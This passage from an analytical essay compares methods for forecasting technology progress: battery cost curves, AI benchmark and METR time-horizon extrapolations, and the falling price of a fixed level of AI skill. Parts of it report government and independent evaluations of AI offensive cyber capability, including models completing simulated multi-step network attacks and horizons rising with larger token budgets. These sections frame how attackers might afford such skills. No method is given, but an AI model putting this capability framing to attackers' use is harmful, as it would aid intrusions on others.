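The true errors may be somewhat larger. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting a new technology can't know whether its costs will fall as those of solar panels did.

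Dividing the error by the yearly rate of change converts it to years, as with a TFDEA score. For the 4.3-year wait until packs cost half as much, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.33 in the logarithm of the price, or about two years. Because *σ* rises almost in proportion to the rate of decline, the error in years depends mainly on how long the wait is and how far back the data go. A faster decline therefore makes the price in a given year harder to predict, without making it much harder to predict when the price will reach a target that is a given number of years away.

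### What energy density adds

Price per kilowatt-hour leaves out much of what makes a battery useful. A phone maker wouldn't accept a cheaper battery that was twice the size, and developers worked hard to make cells smaller and lighter. Ziegler and Trancik found that the best commercial cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and more than 700 in 2018.

They accounted for energy density by dividing the price per kilowatt-hour by it. A cell that stores the same energy then counts as twice as good if it costs half as much or takes up half the space. The table shows how this changes their estimates for 1992–2016.

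| Measure of progress, all cell types | Price alone | Price and energy density |
|---|---|---|
| Fall per year | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| Fall per doubling of total output | 20.4% | 26.6% |
| Fall per doubling of total patent filings | 40.1% | 49.7% |

The rate is faster because energy density rose by nearly 5% a year, and on a logarithmic scale that rise adds to the fall in price. The result depends on weighting price and density equally. Giving density half as much weight would make the fall about 15% a year, and giving it twice as much would make it about 21%. Ziegler and Trancik acknowledge that any weights would be arbitrary without a survey of buyers, and they present equal weights as a first attempt.

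This two-attribute scoring model can measure how fast batteries improved overall, but it can't be used to date a particular combination of price and density, because a cheap, bulky cell can have the same score as an expensive, compact one. The data also don't describe a real frontier, because the prices are industry averages while the densities come from the top 2% of cells each year, and a buyer may not have been able to get that density at the average price.

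Measuring both attributes led Ziegler and Trancik to a prediction they could not have made from the average pack price alone. They suggested that if developers had spent years making cells compact as well as cheap, batteries for stationary storage might get cheaper faster, because size and weight matter less there. By 2025 packs for stationary storage cost about $72 per kilowatt-hour, against $102 for electric cars, and they remained the cheapest kind even after prices rose in 2026. This fits the prediction, although intense competition in China and the switch to lithium iron phosphate also pushed prices down.

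### Scoring forecasts of several attributes

Researchers often publish technology forecasts without checking how well the method predicts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of trend extrapolation, included only 25 of the 327 papers read in full. To qualify, a paper had to describe its methods and data clearly and test its forecasts on a hold-out sample.

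Some battery forecasts cover more than price. Offer, Brandon and colleagues asked experts to estimate what packs for off-grid storage would cost in 2020 and 2030, and how many times they could be charged and discharged before wearing out (their cycle life). The 2020 estimates are now old enough to check. Cost is easier to check than cycle life, since Ziegler and Trancik found few reliable and comparable records of how quickly past cells lost capacity.

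Tudorie's 2012 thesis applied TFDEA, the linear-programming method from the fighter studies, to electric cars. In a 2015 study, Lim, Anderson, Tudorie and a colleague applied it to hybrids, with price as the input and acceleration and fuel economy as the outputs. They estimated a separate rate of change for each market segment. Unlike the fighter model, theirs can in principle estimate when a car that is quick, economical and cheap will arrive. But the rates can't be used to forecast batteries, because a hybrid's performance also depends on its engine, motor and weight.

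Cole's comparison of TFDEA with a regression surface and a growth model is the nearest thing to a scored forecast of several battery attributes. All three methods use several attributes, so the comparison can't show whether any of them would have beaten a simple price curve. Testing that would mean using both kinds of method to predict when cells will reach the same target, such as 700 watt-hours per litre at less than $100 per kilowatt-hour.

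## AI, 2020 to 2026: forecasts from a single benchmark

AI forecasters, like battery forecasters, have mostly followed one number. A price can fall by the same percentage every year without reaching zero, but a test score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through the scores will eventually predict an impossible one. Forecasters avoid this by either transforming the score so that it has no upper limit or replacing it with the length of the tasks a model can complete.

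### A line through the log-odds

A model that solves a share *p* of the tasks has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds are 1 at a score of 50%, 4 at 80% and about 32 at 97%, and they keep growing as the score approaches 100%. The standard forecast assumes that the logarithm of the odds changes at a constant rate:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is the release date, though some forecasters use the logarithm of training compute. Solving for *p* gives an S-shaped curve:

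*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* − *bt*))

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) fits this equation to 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real, user-reported problems in public software. The odds of solving a task grew about 5.8-fold a year from October 2024. At that rate, a score of 50% would rise to 85% after one year and 97% after two. The fit accounts for 78% of the variation, so individual models can score well above or below the fitted curve.

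Six of Kaliaperumal's scores are enough for a small hold-out test.

| Date | Model | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 2.64 | 0.97 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 2.98 | 1.09 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 3.31 | 1.20 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 5.71 | 1.74 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 32.33 | 3.48 |

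A forecaster at the end of November 2025 would have had the first four rows. Counting in months from October 2024, their dates are 0, 7, 10 and 13, and least squares gives

log-odds = 0.07 + 0.098*t*

which means that the odds grow about 3.2-fold a year. For April 2026 (*t* = 18) the line gives log-odds of 1.83, or a score of 86%, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.1%. For July 2026 it gives 89%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%. The line doesn't reach 95% until March 2027, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 95.0% in July 2026, eight months earlier. Fitting all six rows raises the growth rate to 5.4-fold a year, close to Kaliaperumal's estimate.

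Some of the jump in July may come from differences in testing, because OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score itself, while the July scores come from an independent tester. The log-odds scale also magnifies small differences near the ceiling. Going from 96% to 97% counts for about as much as going from 43% to 50%, so a few tasks with faulty answers can distort the trend line.

### How soon the tests ran out

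A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting once the best models solve nearly everything in it. GLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests, lasted about two years, according to Kaliaperumal. Google's BERT scored 80.5 on it in October 2018, and Meta's RoBERTa scored 88.5 nine months later. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, lasted about four years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and o1 scored 91.8% in December 2024, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts.

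SWE-bench Verified also seems to be lasting about two years. Developers are moving to harder tests such as SWE-bench Pro, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 80.0% on Pro by July 2026. Anyone forecasting three years ahead will probably have to switch tests partway through, and a line fitted to scores on the old test can't give the starting score on the new one.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Early forecasts tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores for June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The forecasters used their judgement rather than fitted curves, but they could see the existing scores.

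In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting curves on 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods predict a score directly from release date or training compute. Others first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure. One such measure is Elo, a rating based on people's votes between two models' answers. Another is PC-1, the single combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models.

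They split the models into four groups by date and repeatedly forecast the next group from the earlier ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than training compute on both indirect routes, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. This is convenient because companies publish release dates but often keep training compute secret. But the test was short, with some forecast periods of only two months, so its errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

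Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo route to make real forecasts. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and pass 90% around March, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score Kaliaperumal lists from before January was 76.8%, about ten points below the forecast. The first listed score above 90% is from July 2026, four months after the central forecast, but the list is a selection, so another model may have passed 90% sooner. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to make their forecasts too low, because their method did not account for models that use more computing on each answer.

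*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, was less accurate. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best score then was about 75%, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In Kaliaperumal's list, the first model to pass 85% did so in April 2026, eight months later than predicted.

Both forecasts looked about a year ahead or less, so errors of four to eight months are not small. Both also concern a test of general programming skill. As Pimpale and colleagues mention, David Owen found in 2024 that training compute could predict a model's average score over a large collection of tasks, but not its score on individual tasks. A harmful skill may be more like an individual task.

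### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *L* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

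probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *L* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* divided by 4 to the power of 1/*k*. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.8.

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different odds of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

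The forecast assumes that the horizon doubles every *d* months:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR's original estimate of the doubling time *d*, in March 2025, was about seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of that work, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later estimates of *d* were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave 4.3 months for models since 2023, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports about 3.5 months for the most recent models.

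The assumed growth rate makes a large difference to the forecast within a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. From that starting point, the best horizon in late 2026 would be 16 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, 35 hours if they doubled every 4.3 months and 54 hours if they doubled every 3.5 months.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. By then the measurement was becoming unreliable. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had completed 14 of the 19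 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

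### How solid the trend is

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, although few people may have attempted the task. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. With a 4.3-month doubling time, that shifts the date of a given horizon by about five months.

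Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's scale counts both as tenfold increases. The rapid growth as models crossed that lower range may partly reflect how little the difficulty increased. That would be a reason to expect slower growth afterwards, but so far growth in METR's estimates has sped up.

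A larger objection is that extrapolated horizons overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside each company. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly 20 months of progress at recent rates. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

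The comparison with company data is probably too harsh. If more than a fifth of real requests are vague or impossible, no model can succeed on 80% of them. Hacking is also more like a benchmark than most office work is, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Still, a forecaster who treats an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of an employee's work will predict that ability too early.

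### AISI's cyber horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of narrow tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for example by taking apart a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

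In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A tenfold rise takes 27 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second. The newer estimate looked stable, since leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results for software. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

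Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 4.9 doublings above that, which the slower trend reaches in roughly late 2028 and the faster one in roughly August 2027. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, so even the faster trend seems to have been more than a year too slow. The exact gap is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line and there were only six tasks. AISI had also said that its curve was not a prediction.

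AISI can't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out one model at a time only tests whether any single past result determines the slope, so it couldn't have predicted the jump. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the new models' scores are too close to 100% to show how long a task would have to be before the models began to fail.

It therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks in many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. These networks had no active defences, and AISI gave the models their initial access, so the results don't establish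 that the models could carry out similar attacks on a well-run company.

### Tokens, attempts and tools

Unlike most benchmark trends, AISI's keeps part of the budget constant by limiting tokens. The limit is low, and without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would improve results further. A token limit doesn't limit spending equally across models, though, because 2.5 million tokens cost five times as much on GPT-5.5 as on GPT-5.6 Luna.

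A study by the firm Lyptus Research measured how a larger token budget affects AI models' performance on offensive cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and gave models two million tokens per task. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached a horizon of 3.1 hours. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, giving the model ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed raised its horizon to 10.5 hours.

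At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, though the model hadn't changed. A forecast fitted to the two-million-token results would have put a 10.5-hour horizon in late 2026, even though an attacker willing to pay for more tokens already had it. But the longest task in the study takes about 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure depends on extending the fitted curve. Lyptus also retried only the failures, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

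Repeated attempts can help a lot when success is easy to check. Kaliaperumal gave a small open-weight model 100 school maths problems. It solved 58 with a single answer each, but at least one of four sampled answers was right for 79 of the 100 problems. Choosing the most common answer solved only 62. An attacker who can see which attempt got in benefits from the higher figure, but has to run all four.

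The scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results, makes a similar difference. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold got 62.2% from the same model. At Kaliaperumal's growth rate, that gap equals about eight months of progress. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 90% in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028, 22 months later, with their simple one.

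Training for a particular kind of test can also raise a score more than it raises the broader skill. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, nearly four times the previous record, but it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on a separate set of puzzles called Witness. Kaliaperumal thinks this is consistent with training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3.

### What the method is good for

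A single-benchmark forecast needs only a score and a date for each model, and anyone can refit it in minutes when a new model comes out. The fit to four SWE-bench Verified scores predicted the best score listed five months later to within about a point. A frontier forecast would also have needed the models' prices and running times on the same tasks, and perhaps nobody recorded those for the older models.

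Testing for the best score is also the quickest way to find out that a skill exists. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs and usually take a week or two. AISI tested Mythos Preview early enough that the British government could learn it had completed a simulated network attack before any customer could use the model. The most capable states can pay almost any price per attempt, so they may be able to use a skill as soon as it appears. For an amateur with $1,000, the wait also depends on how fast the price of that level of skill falls.

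## AI, 2023 to 2026: the falling price of a fixed level of skill

Estimates of how fast a given level of AI skill gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Suppose an attack costs 20 times what an amateur can pay. If its price falls 1.7-fold a year, the amateur will be able to afford it after more than five and a half years, but if it falls 900-fold a year, after about five months. The estimates differ so much because researchers have measured different prices at different levels of skill in different years.

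### Three ways to measure the price

The easiest price to track is the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Developers publish token prices, so a forecaster can build a series from old price lists and benchmark results. But two models with the same price per token look equally cheap by this measure, even if one needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer.

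Counting the tokens gives the price of running a whole benchmark:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The output includes the thinking tokens that a reasoning model generates before it answers. Customers pay for these but mostly don't see them.

A buyer also has to pay for failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore calculate the expected cost per correct answer. If one attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, and the attempts are independent, the buyer needs 1/*R* attempts on average, so

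expected cost per correct answer = *C* / *R*

In the invented example of four models, A costs $25 per correct answer, B $3.33, C $9.09 and D only 33 cents. D is the cheapest choice if it has a 30% chance on every task. But if it always solves the same three tasks in ten and always fails the rest, no budget would get the other seven solved. METR's results suggest that real models are often in between, since GPT-5 always failed on about a third of two-hour tasks. Erol and colleagues define their measure for one problem at a time, but anyone who calculates it from a benchmark average wrongly assumes that the average success rate applies to every task.

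The formula also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost, as an attacker usually can.

### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with the actual bills for running them on nine sets of tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved the same competition maths problem.

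| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Output tokens on the problem | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Cost of that output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |
| Total cost of all nine sets of tasks | $527 | $643 |

Gemini's tokens were almost 80% cheaper, but it generated 12 times as many on this problem and cost 22% more across all the tasks. The model with the lower list price had the higher bill in 55 of 252 comparisons. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that this happened in about a third of the 336 comparisons in a later version of the study. It also points out that Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from quality. Some of the models with surprisingly high bills may have given better answers.

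The number of tokens matters even more for agents, which work through many steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model answering a single reasoning question.

Token prices can even fall while the cost of a task rises. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, measured both on its Intelligence Index, a combination of nine benchmarks. Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The new model is also better, so the price of a fixed level of skill did not rise, but a forecaster who tracked only token prices would have missed that the best model costs about twice as much to use.

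### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks had fallen. One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored 33%. These are the cheapest models that scored at least 33%.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
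| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these prices implies a 40-fold fall each year, but the actual prices fell almost 300-fold in the first 14 months and then only 8% in the next seven. The target score of 33% was also easy to reach. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a small, cheap model doesn't need to know much science to do slightly better.

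Across all the tests and scores, Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The slowest decline, measured over 18 months, was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, and it rests on four prices in Epoch's data over seven months: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The last is the price of Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Without it, the same kind of fit gives a decline of about 30-fold a year.

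How fast the price falls depends on the test as well as on the model whose score is the target. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond but only about 16-fold a year on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

### The MIT regression

Gundlach and colleagues, all of them at MIT, measured the price of running a whole benchmark. They took the number of tokens each model had used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest token prices they could find in archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted, separately for each benchmark,

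ln(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*₂*t*

where *p* is the model's score and *t* is the date in years. The score enters as log-odds, as in the benchmark forecasts. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in price for a model with an unchanged score, so if *β*₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e to the power 1.67, or 5.3. The equation is a hedonic price index, like the ones that economists fitted to Intel's processors, with the benchmark score as the only attribute.

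The main estimates exclude every model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. The next table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with and without this filter.

| Benchmark | Undominated models | 90% interval | All models | Undominated open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
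| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The evidence for software is very weak, because only 13 data points passed the filter and the interval includes rising prices. This matters for forecasts of cyber skill, which has more in common with fixing software than with answering science questions.

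The filter raises the estimated rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, depending on the benchmark. In principle, the filtered rate is the right one for a frontier forecast. Gundlach and colleagues think the dominated models improved more slowly on this measure because their developers were pursuing other goals, such as faster responses. But the filter may exaggerate the trend. An early model has few predecessors in the data that could dominate it, so an expensive early model passes more easily than an expensive late one.

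### New skills get cheaper fastest

Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score and fitted a price trend to the cheapest models in each band. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They could not fit a trend well for scores between 40% and 60%, where the price dropped suddenly, probably because of competition.

They suggest that developers of the more capable models may have relied more on distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) or on designs that use only part of the model for each token. Timing could also explain some of the difference. The first model to reach a new score is often an expensive one at its highest reasoning setting, so much of the early price decline may come from developers reaching the same score more efficiently, which leaves fewer easy savings for later.

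If a dangerous skill follows the same pattern, its price will fall quickly at first and more slowly later. At 31-fold a year, a price 20 times above its target would reach it in about ten and a half months, compared with 16 to 22 months at the overall rates of 5- to 10-fold. But a forecaster shouldn't extend the 31-fold rate for several years, because the skill will not stay in the top band for that long.

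### What made prices fall

Companies that sell access to an open-weight model compete with anyone else who can run it, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of computing. They used the price trend for these models to separate technical progress from competition. The price of undominated open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on maths. After correcting for a fall of about 30% a year in the price of a fixed amount of computing, the declines were about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. They attribute these remaining declines to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data and distillation.

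The threefold figure is even more sensitive to the filter than the headline figure is. Without the filter, prices on GPQA-Diamond across all open-weight models fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the saving from hardware alone, which would imply that algorithms got slightly worse. The filtered estimate is more plausible, because the developers of dominated open models were probably not all trying to minimise the price of answering science questions. Still, the true figure is less certain than "about 3" suggests.

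Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, applied data envelopment analysis, the method behind TFDEA, to token prices and quality scores. Du found that the frontier moved outward by a factor of 4.1 during 2024 and did not move in 2025. Only two of 318 models were on the frontier in March 2026, both very cheap and both from the company Liquid.

Du's version of the method probably explains these odd results. The fighter studies required the shares in a mix to add up to 1, but Du left this condition out. Without it, a model with a tenth of another's quality at a tenth of its price counts as equally efficient, so a very cheap, weak model can set the whole frontier. Someone who needs a difficult problem solved can't replace one good model with ten bad ones, so forecasting the price of a hard skill with this method requires the condition.

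Du also found almost no trend in the prices of flagship models. But Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price fell to $5 or less left the group.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 2021–25 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Expected cost per correct answer | May 2024–February 2025 | 3.2-fold (AIME), 24.5-fold (MATH-500) |
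| Gundlach and colleagues, undominated models | Price of running a benchmark | April 2024–November 2025 | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Price of running a benchmark | April 2024–November 2025 | 1.6- to 7.0-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data began later, and they had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

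The later start matters most for GPT-4's science score. The price of matching it had already fallen from $37.50 to 50 cents before their data begin in April 2024, so they miss most of the 40-fold yearly decline. The later start can't explain the 900-fold estimate, because that decline took place between May and December 2024, which their data also cover. The number of models is a better explanation, because the estimate is fitted to only four prices and a single cheap model raises it from about 30-fold to 900-fold.

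Erol and colleagues' figures are harder to compare with the others because they include a human expert, whose fee is the cost of any problem that no model can solve. An AIME problem cost $15.33 on average when only Llama-3.1-8B and the expert were available, and $2.03 when OpenAI's o3-mini replaced Llama. A reasoning model costs a few cents per AIME problem, so most of the $2.03 was presumably the expert's fee for problems o3-mini couldn't solve. The average cost can therefore fall because models can solve more problems, even if the problems they could already solve have not become cheaper.

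Their yearly rates also come from a curve that levels off at a minimum cost. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the part of the cost above that minimum halved every 2.6 months. Projecting the whole price forward at that rate would give dates that are too early.

The same study shows why token prices don't reflect much of the progress on hard problems. Without reasoning models, whose tokens were expensive, the average AIME problem would have cost about five times as much to solve. Taking a vote among three or four attempts, another common way to improve answers, didn't reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of the six tests.

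The price of running a whole task, divided by the success rate where attempts are independent, is the best of these measures for forecasting when a skill will become affordable. On this measure, a reasonable central estimate for AI in general is that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and faster at first for new skills.

### The best models keep getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed score fell. They explain that if computing gets ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best model costs ten times as much to run. Their estimates are rough because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record during the period.

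Some of the apparent progress on benchmarks therefore came from higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, the best models' log-odds rose 48% faster than those of undominated models with cost held constant. The gap was 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the results, may have improved software and maths skills without directly raising the cost of using the model. If cyber skill improves in the same way, its benchmark trend will be a better guide to what a small budget can buy than the trend on science questions is.

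The rising price of new skills and the falling price of old ones together determine how long a skill stays out of reach. Suppose the newest skill costs *s* times as much each year as the previous year's newest skill did, and the price of any given skill falls *r*-fold a year. For someone with a fixed budget, the wait for the newest skill then gets longer each year by

ln(*s*) / ln(*r*) years

A skill that first appears a year later than another takes almost six months longer to become affordable if *s* = 3 and *r* = 10, and about 22 months longer if *s* = 18 and *r* = 5. Adding a fixed lag to a benchmark trend would therefore give dates that are too early by a growing margin. If new skills get cheaper at the 31-fold rate, the margin grows more slowly, with the wait increasing by about four months a year when *s* = 3.

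### Ord and Denain on whether the cost lasts

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued that expensive AI use will be a lasting economic burden. Jean-Stanislas Denain summarises and answers the argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Ord thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but someone has to pay for the longer outputs every time to get the benefit. Ord also thinks reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in the computing used to answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain would take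 10,000 times as much training.

Denain agrees that new skills can be expensive to use but doubts that they stay expensive. Ord's related analysis included only models that were the best available at release, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same skill later became. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so a comparison of token prices alone would have shown a rise, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, which is equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

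Denain's overall estimate is also a 5- to 10-fold price drop a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

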